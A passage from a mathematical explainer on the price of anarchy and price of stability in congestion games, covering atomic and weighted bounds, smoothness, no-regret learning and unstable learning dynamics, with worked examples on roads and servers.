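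The result also depends on the condition on demand shares. Suppose one group of drivers has Pigou's two roads and a demand of 1, while a second group has its own road that takes no time. If only the second group's demand grows, the price of anarchy stays at 4/3 even as total demand goes to infinity. The same could happen in a city where traffic grows mainly in uncongested suburbs. The result still holds with changing shares if the origin-destination pairs whose best routes have travel times that grow at the benchmark rate keep a non-negligible part of total demand, and every other pair has a route whose travel time grows no faster than that.

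As total demand M grows, the efficiency loss can fade quickly or slowly. Wu and colleagues showed that if all roads follow the Bureau of Public Roads curve with power 4, the gap between the price of anarchy and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/M⁴. With two parallel roads that take x and x² minutes when they carry traffic x, the gap shrinks only at the rate 1/√M.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that in very heavy traffic a planner would gain little from tolls or rerouting. The gain is small relative to total travel time, but the number of minutes lost can still grow. On the roads that take x and x² minutes, a demand of 10,000 gives a price of anarchy of about 1.0009, yet selfish routing adds almost 9 minutes to the average driver's trip, which takes about 9,900 minutes. This loss grows roughly with the square root of demand. If all roads follow the engineers' curve with the same power,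 the loss per driver stays bounded.

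## How much is lost when there are finitely many players?

With affine costs, the price of anarchy can reach 5/2 in an atomic game, compared with at most 4/3 for fluid traffic. *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) and *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein) independently proved the 5/2 bound. The best equilibrium in these games costs at most about 1.577 times the optimum.

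### The 5/2 bound

Suppose each user of a facility with load x has cost ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative and may differ between facilities. Let x be a facility's load in a pure Nash equilibrium and y its load in the optimum.

In equilibrium, player i cannot lower their cost by switching alone to their strategy in the optimum. If a facility in that strategy has equilibrium load x, its load after the switch is x if player i was already using it and x + 1 if not. Player i's equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum of a(x + 1) + b over the facilities in their optimal strategy.

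Now add up these conditions over all players. Each facility appears on the right-hand side once for every player who uses it in the optimum, which is y times, so

C(x) ≤ Σ y·[a(x + 1) + b], summed over every facility.

As in the fluid case, the right-hand side mixes the loads of two outcomes. To separate them, we use an inequality that holds for all whole numbers x and y from zero up:

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

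If y = 0, the left-hand side is zero. If y = 1, the inequality simplifies to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0. This holds for every whole number x, because it fails only when x is strictly between 1 and 2. If y ≥ 2, the right-hand side exceeds the left by at least 11y²/12 − y, which is positive.

Multiplying by a takes care of the part of the cost that depends on load. The fixed part is easier, since yb is at most (5/3)yb + (1/3)xb. Together they give

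C(x) ≤ (5/3)·C(y) + (1/3)·C(x),

so two thirds of the equilibrium cost is at most five thirds of the optimal cost, and the ratio is at most 5/2. The bound also covers mixed equilibria, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) show in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*.

### Three players and six facilities

For y = 1, the whole-number inequality is an equality when x is 1 or 2, and for larger y it is always strict. A game can therefore reach 5/2 only if every facility that costs anything has exactly one user in the optimum and one or two in equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found such a game with six facilities, g₁ to g₃ and h₁ to h₃, where each user of a facility incurs a cost equal to the facility's load.

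| Player | Optimal strategy | Equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁, h₁ | g₂, h₂, h₃ |
| 2 | g₂, h₂ | g₃, h₃, h₁ |
| 3 | g₃, h₃ | g₁, h₁, h₂ |

If everyone plays their optimal strategy, each facility has one user and each player has a cost of 2. No outcome has a lower cost, because every strategy contains at least two facilities, each with a cost of at least 1.

If everyone plays the other strategy, each g has one user and each h has two, so each player pays 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If player 1 alone switches to g₁ and h₁, they share g₁ with player 3 and h₁ with players 2 and 3, so they still pay 2 + 3 = 5. The same holds for the other two players, so this is an equilibrium, with a social cost of 15 against an optimum of 6. All three players are indifferent, though, and a slightly higher cost for their current strategies would make them switch.

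The same pattern works for any larger number of players arranged in a circle. With two players, the loss is at most a factor of 2. It reaches 2, for example, when player 1 chooses between {A} and {B, P}, player 2 chooses between {B} and {A, Q}, and each facility's cost again equals its load. In one equilibrium, both players use two facilities at a total cost of 2 each, because a player who switched would share a single facility and still have a cost of 2. In the optimum, each player uses one facility at a cost of 1.

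The loss can be just as large in ordinary road networks. Awerbuch and colleagues use three towns, U, V and W. Each of the roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V takes as many minutes as it has drivers, while the roads back to U take no time. There are four drivers. One travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V.

If all four drive directly, each takes 1 minute. In the bad equilibrium, each goes through the third town. Both roads out of U then have two drivers and both roads between V and W have one, so the two drivers who start in U take 3 minutes and the other two take 2. None of them would save time by switching to the direct road, because a driver from U would be the third on it and still take 3 minutes, and a driver from V or W would be the second and still take 2. The four drivers take 10 minutes in total, compared with 4 if they all drive directly.

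The price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 5/2 even when each player uses only one facility, chosen from a list of permitted ones. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010) construct such games in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, where the facilities are servers.

### Why the loss can exceed 4/3

For fluid traffic, the equilibrium condition is C(x) ≤ Σ y(ax + b). The atomic condition replaces x with x + 1 on the right-hand side, which adds Σ ay. This extra term makes the condition weaker, so it allows worse outcomes.

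In the bad equilibrium of the three-player game, g₁ and h₁ have loads of 1 and 2. At those loads, player 1's optimal strategy would cost 3 instead of 5, and a driver too small to affect the loads would switch to it. Player 1 does not switch because they would add a full unit to both loads. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis call this effect "integrality" in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*. The optimum is also an equilibrium of the three-player game, since a player who deviated from it alone would have a cost of 6 instead of 2.

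If we replace each of the three players in this worst-case atomic game with one unit of fluid traffic, the bad equilibrium disappears and the price of anarchy falls from 5/2 to 1, because every cost is proportional to load.

The loss depends on how many players share each facility, not on how many there are in the whole game. Suppose there are two copies of each of the three players. If all six play the bad strategies, the loads double and each player's cost is 10, but any of them can switch and reduce it to 3 + 5 = 8, so the outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

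We can turn this into a general bound. If the optimum puts at least m players on every facility it uses, the extra term Σ ay is at most C(y)/m. The argument for fluid traffic bounds the rest by C(y) + ¼·C(x). Therefore

C(x) ≤ (1 + 1/m)·C(y) + ¼·C(x),

and the price of anarchy is at most (4/3)(1 + 1/m). With 100 players on each facility, that is less than 1.35. A loss of 5/2 is a realistic worry for a few large jobs on a few servers, but not for a motorway.

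### Players with the same strategies

The bound is slightly lower in symmetric games, where all players have the same strategies to choose from. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that with N players it is exactly

(5N − 2)/(2N + 1).

This gives 1.6 for two players, 1.86 for three and 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2 as N grows.

In a symmetric game, each player could switch to any of the N strategies that make up the optimum, so we can average the equilibrium condition over all of them. Some of those strategies contain facilities that the player already uses, and switching would not raise the load there. This overlap reduces the right-hand side of the summed condition by (1/N)·Σ axy. The whole-number inequality then gives the formula.

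A game with ten facilities reaches the bound for two players. Each facility costs each of its users the number of players using it, and the facilities form two groups of five. In the optimum, each player takes a different group, at a cost of 5. In the bad equilibrium, each player uses three facilities in each group and shares one of them with the other player, so each player's cost is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 per group, or 8 in total. A player who switched to a whole group would use two facilities alone and share three, which also costs 8. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is therefore 8/5.

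This is not a road network, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias did not know whether symmetric network games could be as bad. Hao and Michini (2023) report in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* that Correa and co-authors later showed they can be, with affine costs and in the limit of many players. Hao and Michini also prove that symmetry makes very little difference in networks with polynomial costs. Symmetry matters more when each player picks just one server. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, the price of anarchy for affine costs then drops from 5/2 to 4/3 if every server is open to every player.

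### Players with different weights

In a weighted game, the social cost counts each player's time in proportion to their weight. Awerbuch and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy for affine costs is then (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618.

The proof again starts from the condition that nobody gains by switching to their optimal strategy. Player i would now add wᵢ to the load instead of 1. We multiply each player's condition by their weight and add them all up. On each facility, the squared weights of the players who use it in the optimum sum to at most y², so

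C(x) ≤ Σ axy + C(y).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that Σ axy is at most √(C(x)·C(y)). If r² is the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost, dividing by C(y) gives r² ≤ r + 1. The largest r that satisfies this is the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, so the equilibrium cost is at most φ + 1, or about 2.618, times the optimal cost.

The network of three towns reaches this bound if the two drivers who start in U have weight φ and the other two have weight 1. The equilibrium load on every congestible road is then φ times the optimal load. This is impossible with equal players, because their loads are whole numbers and no ratio of whole numbers equals φ. The bound rises from 5/2 for equal players to 2.618 for weighted players only because the whole-number inequality no longer holds.

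The weighted bound also holds for mixed equilibria.

### When only the worst-off player counts

A planner may care about the longest trip rather than the total travel time. In symmetric games with affine costs, the bound hardly changes. The worst-off player could switch to any of the strategies used in the optimal outcome, and averaging over these switches shows that the maximum cost in equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the smallest maximum cost possible.

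In asymmetric games the ratio has no constant bound and can grow with the square root of the number of players. Suppose a long-distance driver has to use ten stretches of main road, each of which takes as many minutes as it has drivers. For each stretch, nine local drivers can choose between the main road and private lanes that take 10 minutes. If the local drivers all use the main road, each stretch has ten drivers and takes 10 minutes, so they have no reason to switch, and the long-distance driver spends 100 minutes on the road. If the local drivers all used their lanes, nobody's trip would take more than 10 minutes.

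In this game of 91 players, the longest travel time is ten times as long as necessary. With k stretches and k − 1 local drivers on each, the ratio is k and the number of players is k² − k + 1. Total travel time is only about 10% higher than it would be with the local drivers on their lanes, at 1,000 minutes instead of 910, so a good bound on the total can still allow a very bad outcome for one person.

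The ratio grows no faster than √N. Let M be the lowest achievable highest cost, and suppose each facility's cost equals its load. In an assignment that achieves M, the player who is worst off at equilibrium uses at most M facilities. If S is the sum of the equilibrium loads on those facilities, that player's equilibrium cost is at most S + M. By Cauchy–Schwarz, S² is at most M times the total equilibrium cost. The 5/2 theorem limits that total to (5/2)NM, so S is at most M·√(5N/2). The highest equilibrium cost is therefore at most (1 + √(5N/2))M.

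Choosing a better equilibrium does not help either. If the private lanes take slightly more than 10 minutes, the local drivers prefer the main road whatever anyone else does, and the bad outcome is the only equilibrium.

### Steeper costs

For polynomial costs with non-negative coefficients, the proof has the same two steps. With quadratic costs, a player who switches faces a cost proportional to (x + 1)², and the inequality we need is

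y(x + 1)² ≤ (115/19)y³ + (7/19)x³.

This holds for all whole numbers and gives a price of anarchy of at most (115/19)/(1 − 7/19) = 115/12, or about 9.58. Aland and co-authors found the best such constants for every degree d. Their result, as Gairing states it, is that the price of anarchy equals

[(k + 1)^(2d+1) − k^(d+1)·(k + 2)^d] / [(k + 1)^(d+1) − (k + 2)^d + (k + 1)^d − k^(d+1)].

Here k is q rounded down, where q is the positive solution of (q + 1)^d = q^(d+1). For affine costs, q is the golden ratio and k = 1, so the formula gives (8 − 3)/(4 − 3 + 2 − 1) = 5/2. For d = 2, q is about 2.15 and k = 2, so the formula gives (243 − 128)/(27 − 16 + 9 − 8) = 115/12.

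The games that reach these values extend the three-player example. For d = 2, four players sit in a circle, and each owns two facilities, an expensive one with cost 11x² and a cheap one with cost x². In the optimum, each player uses their own two facilities and has a cost of 12. In the bad equilibrium, each player uses the expensive facilities of the next two players and the cheap ones of all three others. Each expensive facility then has two users and each cheap one has three, so each player's cost is 2 × 44 + 3 × 9 = 115. Switching to their own two facilities would give a player the same cost, 99 + 16 = 115.

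When players have weights, the price of anarchy is q^(d+1). *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) lists its values for d = 1, 2 and 3 as 2.618, 9.909 and 47.82. The first two are close to the values for equal players, but the third is higher than the equal-player value of 41.5.

With finitely many players, the worst-case loss grows much faster with the degree d than it does in the fluid model. The worst loss for fluid traffic is of order d/ln d. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* gives the order for atomic games as (d/ln d)^(d+1). At d = 4, the power in the engineers' road curve, fluid traffic loses at most a factor of 2.15, while finitely many players can lose a factor of 268. When a facility costs x⁴, a second user multiplies its cost by 16, which strongly deters switching. On a road with 1,000 cars, one more car raises x⁴ by only 0.4%, so the factor of 268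 has little relevance to traffic.

Steep costs also rule out an atomic version of Roughgarden and Tardos's comparison between selfish routing and an optimum that carries twice the traffic. If we replace each driver in the optimum with c drivers on the same route, the total cost rises by a factor of at most c^(d+1) when costs have degree d. For any fixed c, the price of anarchy exceeds this factor once d is large enough. Awerbuch and colleagues therefore point out that no fixed multiple of the traffic makes the optimum at least as costly as selfish routing for every degree.

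### The best equilibrium

In the three-player game, the optimum is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 even though the price of anarchy is 5/2. To bound the price of stability in general, we need one good equilibrium in every game, which we can find using Rosenthal's potential.

With affine costs, a facility with load x adds a(1 + 2 + … + x) + bx to the potential, so

Φ = ½·C(x) + ½·Σ (a + b)x.

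Each user of a facility has a cost of at least a + b, so the last sum is at most the social cost C(x), and the potential is always between C(x)/2 and C(x). An outcome that minimizes the potential then has at most twice the optimal social cost, by the same argument as for fluid traffic. Such an outcome is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is at most 2.

This argument uses only the potential and ignores the fact that no player gains by switching. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias added the two conditions together and lowered the bound to 1.6. Caragiannis and colleagues gave the potential condition a weight of 2√3 − 3, or about 0.46, and the equilibrium condition the remaining 0.54. This gives

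1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577,

which is exact, because Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already constructed games that come arbitrarily close to it.

One simple game in their family has four drivers and four roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Driver 1 can take road 1 and then a private lane of 5.01 minutes, or take roads 2, 3 and 4. The other drivers have the corresponding choices. If k of the other three drivers choose three roads, a driver's trip takes 6 + k minutes by three roads and 6.01 + k minutes by their own road and lane. Three roads are always faster, so all four drivers choose them and take 9 minutes each. If they all took their own road and lane, each trip would take 6.01 minutes. Total travel time in the only equilibrium is about 1.5 times the optimum, and larger games in the family bring the ratio up to 1.577.

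For polynomials of degree d, the potential is at least 1/(d + 1) of the social cost, so the same argument bounds the price of stability by d + 1. Christodoulou and Gairing found the exact values, which grow only linearly with d. Gairing gives them as 2.36 for d = 2, 3.32 for d = 3 and 4.40 for d = 4.

Weights remove much of this advantage. With affine costs, the potential for weighted games still bounds the price of stability by 2. But *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) proves that with polynomial costs, the price of stability can grow exponentially with the degree, even in networks.

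### When the best equilibrium is the right measure

The price of stability is useful when someone can choose where the players start or what they are told. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias imagine a trusted mediator who advises each player privately. If the advice forms an equilibrium, nobody gains by ignoring it, so the mediator can recommend the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. A navigation service could get the three players to the optimum by recommending routes, but it could not help the four drivers, because they would ignore any advice to use their lanes.

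The bound of 1.577 applies to every equilibrium whose potential is no higher than that of the optimum, not only to the best equilibrium. A planner can reach such an equilibrium by starting all players in the optimum and letting them make selfish improvements one at a time. Each move lowers the potential, so whichever improvements the players choose, they eventually reach an equilibrium with at most 1.577 times the optimal cost, although this may take a long time.

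Players may also stay in the optimum if they don't switch for every gain. With affine costs, no player's cost in the optimum is more than twice what it would be if they alone switched. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore get a price of stability of 1 for players who switch only when doing so cuts their cost by more than half.

When nobody coordinates the players or controls their starting point, only the price of anarchy gives a guarantee. In each row of the table, social cost is total cost unless otherwise noted, and players have equal weights unless the row is labeled "weighted".

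| Costs and players | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, nonatomic | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Affine, atomic | 5/2 | 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577 |
| Affine, atomic, N players with the same strategies | (5N − 2)/(2N + 1) | at most 1.577 |
| Affine, atomic, weighted | (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618 | at most 2 |
| Affine, atomic, highest cost | of order √N | of order √N |
| Affine, atomic, highest cost, same strategies | at most 5/2 | at most 5/2 |
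| Degree 2, nonatomic | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Degree 2, atomic | 115/12 ≈ 9.58 | 2.36 |
| Degree 4, nonatomic | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Degree 4, atomic | 268 | 4.40 |
| Degree d, nonatomic | of order d/ln d | of order d/ln d |
| Degree d, atomic | of order d/ln d, to the power d + 1 | of order d |

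## Do the loss bounds hold when players are still learning?

The 5/2 bound for affine costs limits the loss at equilibrium, but players can need exponentially many moves to get there. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, proved that the bound also holds for the average cost of players who never reach equilibrium, provided that none of them would have done better in the long run by sticking to one strategy. More recently, researchers have studied whether learning players ever reach the equilibria behind such bounds, and whether they meet Roughgarden's condition.

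### Smooth games

The proof of the 5/2 bound uses only one fact about equilibrium, which is that no player gains by switching alone to their strategy in the optimum. The rest is an inequality about loads that holds in every outcome. Roughgarden turns this into a definition. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), summed over every player i.

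Here C is the social cost, and Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) is player i's cost if i alone switches from s to their strategy in s*.

Now let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s* the optimum, with λ > 0 and μ < 1. Then

C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s)
≤ Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)
≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The first line is the definition of social cost, the second holds because no player gains by switching, and the third follows from smoothness. Rearranging gives (1 − μ)·C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). Games with affine costs are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a bound of 5/2. For fluid traffic, the corresponding values are λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which give a bound of 4/3.

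The definition of smoothness does not involve equilibrium, so a game can be smooth even if it has no pure equilibrium. Weighted games with quadratic costs therefore have a finite loss bound, even though the players in some of them, like the car and the lorry, never settle.

### Players without regret

A player's regret is their average cost over many rounds minus what the best single strategy would have cost them on average, given what the others did. A player has no regret if this difference tends to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Several simple learning rules guarantee this whatever the other players do. One is multiplicative weights, in which a player shifts probability after each round towards the strategies that would have cost less. If the steps are small enough, average regret after T rounds is of order 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many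 rounds.

To extend the bound to such players, let sᵗ be the outcome in round t, and let δᵢᵗ be the amount player i would have saved in that round by playing sᵢ*. The three-line proof becomes

C(sᵗ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(sᵗ) + Σ δᵢᵗ.

The strategy sᵢ* is the same in every round, so player i's average saving from switching to it over all rounds is at most their average regret, which tends to zero. The long-run average social cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

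The same argument works for a random outcome. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, chance draws an outcome from a known distribution, and no player can lower their expected cost by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw. Therefore

E[C(s)] = Σ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)],

and the expected social cost has the same bound. The two results are nearly equivalent, because the outcomes of no-regret play occur with frequencies that approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

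One of Roughgarden's examples has four players and six servers, and each player's cost is the number of players on their server. In a pure equilibrium, all four use different servers and each has a cost of 1. Suppose instead that the players use only the odd-numbered or only the even-numbered servers, with two players sharing one server and the other two alone, and that all such arrangements are equally likely. Each player's average cost is then 1.5. A player who committed to any one server would find an average of 0.5 other players there and would also have an average cost of 1.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

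But a player who learns that they are about to use server 1 can infer that server 2 is empty and that their cost there would be only 1. A correlated equilibrium excludes such cases, because no player can gain by switching even after learning their own part of the draw. Mixed equilibria are correlated equilibria in which the players' draws are independent. The bound covers all of these equilibria.

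Smoothness also gives bounds for players who are only near an equilibrium. If players accept costs up to 10% above their best alternative, the bound for affine costs rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. Roughgarden also proves a result for players who make best replies one at a time. If the player with the most to gain always moves next, or the next player is random, the social cost spends little time far above the bound. When it is well above the bound, the amounts by which players could reduce their own costs by switching alone to their strategies in the optimal outcome add up to a sizeable share of the social cost. The best available move therefore lowers the potential by a noticeable fraction, which can happen only a polynomial number of times.

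### Why no other method gives a lower bound

A method that proves so much at once might be expected to give weaker bounds for pure equilibria. For congestion games it does not. Smoothness follows from a condition on single facilities,

c(x + 1)·y ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x),

for every allowed cost function c and all whole numbers x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. Take any set of cost functions that are non-negative and never fall with load. Roughgarden's completeness theorem states that the lowest λ/(1 − μ) this condition permits is exactly the worst price of anarchy, over pure equilibria, of all congestion games with those costs.

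The proof builds the worst game from the condition itself. Each choice of c, x and y excludes part of the (λ, μ) plane. For c(x) = x, two choices matter:

- x = 1 and y = 1 require λ + μ ≥ 2.
- x = 2 and y = 1 require λ + 4μ ≥ 3.

The two boundary lines cross at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. They also give the load on each facility in the three-player game with facilities g₁ to g₃ and h₁ to h₃, where y is the load in the optimum and x is the load in the bad equilibrium. For most other sets of cost functions, two such inequalities also determine two rings of facilities, and the players' strategies are arranged around these rings.

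The theorem covers all games with the given costs, and it can fail if we also restrict the strategies. For example, when each player may use any one server, the bound of 4/3 holds only for pure equilibria. If the four players above choose among the six servers at random, each has an expected cost of 1.5 instead of 1, a ratio above 4/3. A smoothness proof of 4/3 would also apply to this mixed equilibrium, so no such proof can exist.

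### Learning moves away from the worst equilibria

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that learning players would leave the equilibria that attain these bounds. In the three-player game, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities with which the players choose their optimal strategies. All three are zero in the bad equilibrium. Player 1's bad strategy costs 5 + q₂, and the optimal one costs 5 − q₂ − 2q₃. These costs are equal only if the other two players never use their optimal strategies. If each uses it 10% of the time, player 1's bad strategy costs 5.1 and the optimal one costs 4.7.

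The expected potential is 12 − 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃), so the bad equilibrium has the highest potential in the game. It is a saddle point of the formula, which would rise if one probability went up and another fell below zero, but players cannot choose negative probabilities. In the network of three towns, the bad equilibrium is a saddle point even among the probabilities players can choose. The potential is 8 at the bad equilibrium, 4 at the optimum, and 9 if the drivers from U to V and from V to W go directly while the other two take detours.

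The theorem assumes that players randomise independently and adjust their probabilities continuously, in a way that lowers the expected potential whenever they are not in equilibrium. Both bad equilibria are unstable under such learning. In the three-player game, players who start with some probability on each strategy cannot end up in the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove instability for these two standard examples and expect it in worst-case games with other cost functions.

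The 5/2 bound still holds despite this objection. It covers all equilibria, so it need not predict the typical one, and players who start exactly at the bad equilibrium have no reason to leave. The objection is a reason against using 5/2 as a forecast, but its strength depends on whether games that are nearly as bad have equilibria that players would stay in.

### The stability margin

If each player's optimal strategy in the three-player game also includes a private lane that takes k minutes, each player at the bad equilibrium now strictly prefers their current strategy by k minutes. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown measure this preference with the stability margin S. S is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone from the worst equilibrium to their optimal strategy, divided by the social cost of that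 equilibrium. If there are several such equilibria or optima, S is the largest value. In this game, S is 3k/15, or k/5.

The margin fits directly into the smoothness argument. By definition, the players' costs after switching alone add up to (1 + S)·C(s), and smoothness limits that sum to λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s). The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is therefore at most

λ/(1 − μ + S),

a bound that Hill, Collins and Brown credit to Seaton and Brown's work of 2023. It equals the ordinary bound only when S = 0. No player can gain by switching from an equilibrium, so their losses can add up to zero only if each loss is zero. Every player in a game that attains the worst case is therefore indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their optimal one.

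The table applies this to the three-player game. If all three players try their optimal strategies with the same probability, and that probability is above k/4, those strategies have a lower cost and learning leads to the optimum. Below k/4, learning leads back to the bad equilibrium.

| Private lane, k minutes | Price of anarchy (pure) | Stability margin | Bound with the margin | Probability above which players escape |
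|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 1.92 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 50% |

So the loss does not vanish as soon as the tie breaks. A loss factor of 2 is still possible when players experiment a fair amount, but a factor of 2.4 is not.

Hill, Collins and Brown also prove the indifference result for games with tolls, provided that costs are convex and each toll depends linearly on its own facility's cost function. They replace the formula with a linear program, which gives a smaller bound for some margins when costs are polynomials of degree 1 to 5. In their tests with eight players and cubic costs, the bound fell as the margin grew, with or without tolls. They do not know whether it is the smallest possible, and their results cover only pure equilibria.

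A large margin guarantees a small loss, but the loss can be small without one. For example, if the only equilibrium is also the only optimum, the margin is zero and there is no efficiency loss.

### What no regret permits

The no-regret condition is weak enough to allow plainly foolish play. Piliouras and colleagues consider two players choosing between two servers, each with a cost equal to its load. Players can also pay a surcharge of less than ½, which gives them no benefit. Suppose the surcharge is 0.1, and the players use different servers, swap every round, and always pay it. Each then has a cost of 1.1 per round. A player who stayed on one server and skipped the surcharge would share that server in half the rounds, for an average cost of 1.5. Neither player therefore has any regret, although both could save 0.1 in every round by skipping the surcharge.

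The learning rules in this example were constructed only to show what the condition permits. Each player follows a fixed schedule and switches to an ordinary learning rule only if the costs differ from those expected. The theorem therefore does not establish how common learning rules behave. The total cost of 2.2 is also only 10% above the optimum.

The cost bound itself permits worse outcomes, including some that sensible players would not accept. If ten players all choose the same one of two such servers, each has a cost of 10 and the total is twice the optimum, which is within the bound of 5/2. Yet any of them could have had an expected cost of 5.5 by tossing a coin to choose a server, whatever the other nine did.

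### Costs with negative intercepts

The 5/2 theorem requires costs of the form ax + b, where b is not negative. Piliouras and colleagues argue that this excludes reasonable cases. For example, if a machine takes 1 second per task and needs 1 second to reset between tasks, the cost at load x is 2x − 1. This is positive at every load that can occur, but b is −1. Curves fitted to data can also have negative coefficients.

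They prove that if b may be negative, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players and costs that are positive and rising at every load of 1 or more. Their smallest example has two servers, each of which costs ε² for a single user and ε per user when two share it, where ε is less than ½. If the players use different servers, their total cost is 2ε². If each player chooses a server by tossing a coin, which is a mixed equilibrium, the expected total is ε + ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 50.5 times the optimum.

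Learning would move players away from that mixed equilibrium, but not from the bad equilibrium in their other example. Two players each choose between two pairs of facilities, and their choices always overlap in exactly one facility. The shared facility determines whether both players have a cost of 1, w, or w + 1, where w is greater than 1. The outcomes with costs 1 and w are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone would have a cost of w + 1. The pure price of anarchy is therefore w, which can be arbitrarily large.

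For w = 2, Piliouras and colleagues calculate that players who start with random probabilities reach the bad equilibrium 26% of the time under replicator dynamics, the continuous version of multiplicative weights, so the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every player's cost in every outcome changes nobody's preferences, so the players learn exactly as before. But the equilibrium costs become 0.01 and 1.01, and the average cost is about 27 times the optimum.

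That objection to reading the ratio as a measure of behavior is fair, but the unbounded result already follows from completeness. With x = y = 1, the condition on facilities is c(2) ≤ (λ + μ)·c(1). If a second user multiplies the cost by R, then λ + μ must be at least R. Roughgarden shows that μ cannot be negative when all costs are positive, so λ/(1 − μ) is greater than R − 1. A set of cost functions that allows arbitrarily large R therefore has no finite bound. The new examples also show that two players are enough for the ratio to be unbounded.

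For the machine, R is 3, and the same method gives the conditions λ + μ ≥ 3 and λ + 6μ ≥ 5. Both hold with equality at λ = 2.6 and μ = 0.4, so the price of anarchy is at most 13/3, or about 4.33. The three-player game attains this bound if every g has cost 2x − 1 and every h has twice that, since each player's cost is then 13 in the bad equilibrium and 3 in the optimum. A negative intercept therefore weakens the guarantee, but for positive affine costs the guarantee is lost only if a second user can multiply the cost without limit. On a road, a second car hardly changes the travel time, and the engineers' curve has no negative coefficients.

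### Learning in large steps

In nonatomic games, the difficulty is that drivers who react too strongly may never reach equilibrium. Unstable equilibria are not a problem, because all equilibria have the same cost. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses every day between two identical roads that take xᵖ hours at load x. Multiplicative weights with step size a divides the ratio of traffic on road 1 to traffic on road 2 by e^(a·d) each day, where d is how many hours longer road 1 took.

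Suppose p = 1, a = 5.49, and 90% of drivers start on road 1. Road 1 then takes 0.9 hours and road 2 takes 0.1, so the ratio of drivers on road 1 to drivers on road 2 is divided by about 81, going from 9 to 1 to 1 to 9. The next day the drivers overreact in the other direction, and the split keeps reversing forever. The average trip takes 0.82 hours every day, compared with 0.5 under an even split.

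For any p ≥ 1, Piliouras and colleagues prove that the even split becomes unstable once a exceeds 2^(p+1)/p, and that almost every starting point then leads to a two-day cycle of this kind. As a grows, nearly all drivers use the same road each day, and the average cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum. For p = 4 this limit is 16 times the optimum, whereas the cost at equilibrium is at most 2.15 times the optimum in any network with such costs.

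This cycle is regular, but another of their examples is chaotic. In it, drivers use gradient descent with a large fixed step on two unequal roads. The equilibrium puts 74% of traffic on one road, but the drivers keep overshooting it by varying amounts and never settle into a repeating pattern.

The 2ᵖ result does not contradict the extension theorem, because these drivers have regret. In the example with p = 1, a driver who always took the same road would average 0.5 hours instead of 0.82. With smaller steps, traffic can converge to the even split. For p = 1, it does so whenever a is below 4. For p = 4, convergence is guaranteed when a is below 8, but only from starting points near the even split. At a = 6.7, traffic that starts close to a cycle between 10% and 90% still settles into that cycle, where total travel time is over nine times the optimum.

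Piliouras and colleagues answer that drivers have no easy way to choose a small enough step. If drivers react to delay in minutes, a grows with the p-th power of total traffic. With p = 4, doubling the traffic multiplies a by 16, so drivers who adjusted smoothly at a = 1 would overshoot at a = 16. Piliouras and colleagues also cite work by Bielawski and co-authors in which chaos persists when groups of drivers learn at different rates.

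Whether this happens on a real road depends on how many people change routes in response to yesterday's delays. In the cycle with p = 1, 80% of drivers change roads every night. That seems implausible for commuters, but more plausible for programs that all route traffic by the same recent measurements.

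## How large is the loss on real roads?

Studies of real road networks estimate the price of anarchy at up to 1.3 for trips across Boston, London and New York, and at about 1.5 on the highways of eastern Massachusetts. Researchers have to compute the optimum from a model, because no city has ever sent all its drivers along the routes a planner would choose. They often compute the equilibrium from a model too.

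### From a road map to a ratio

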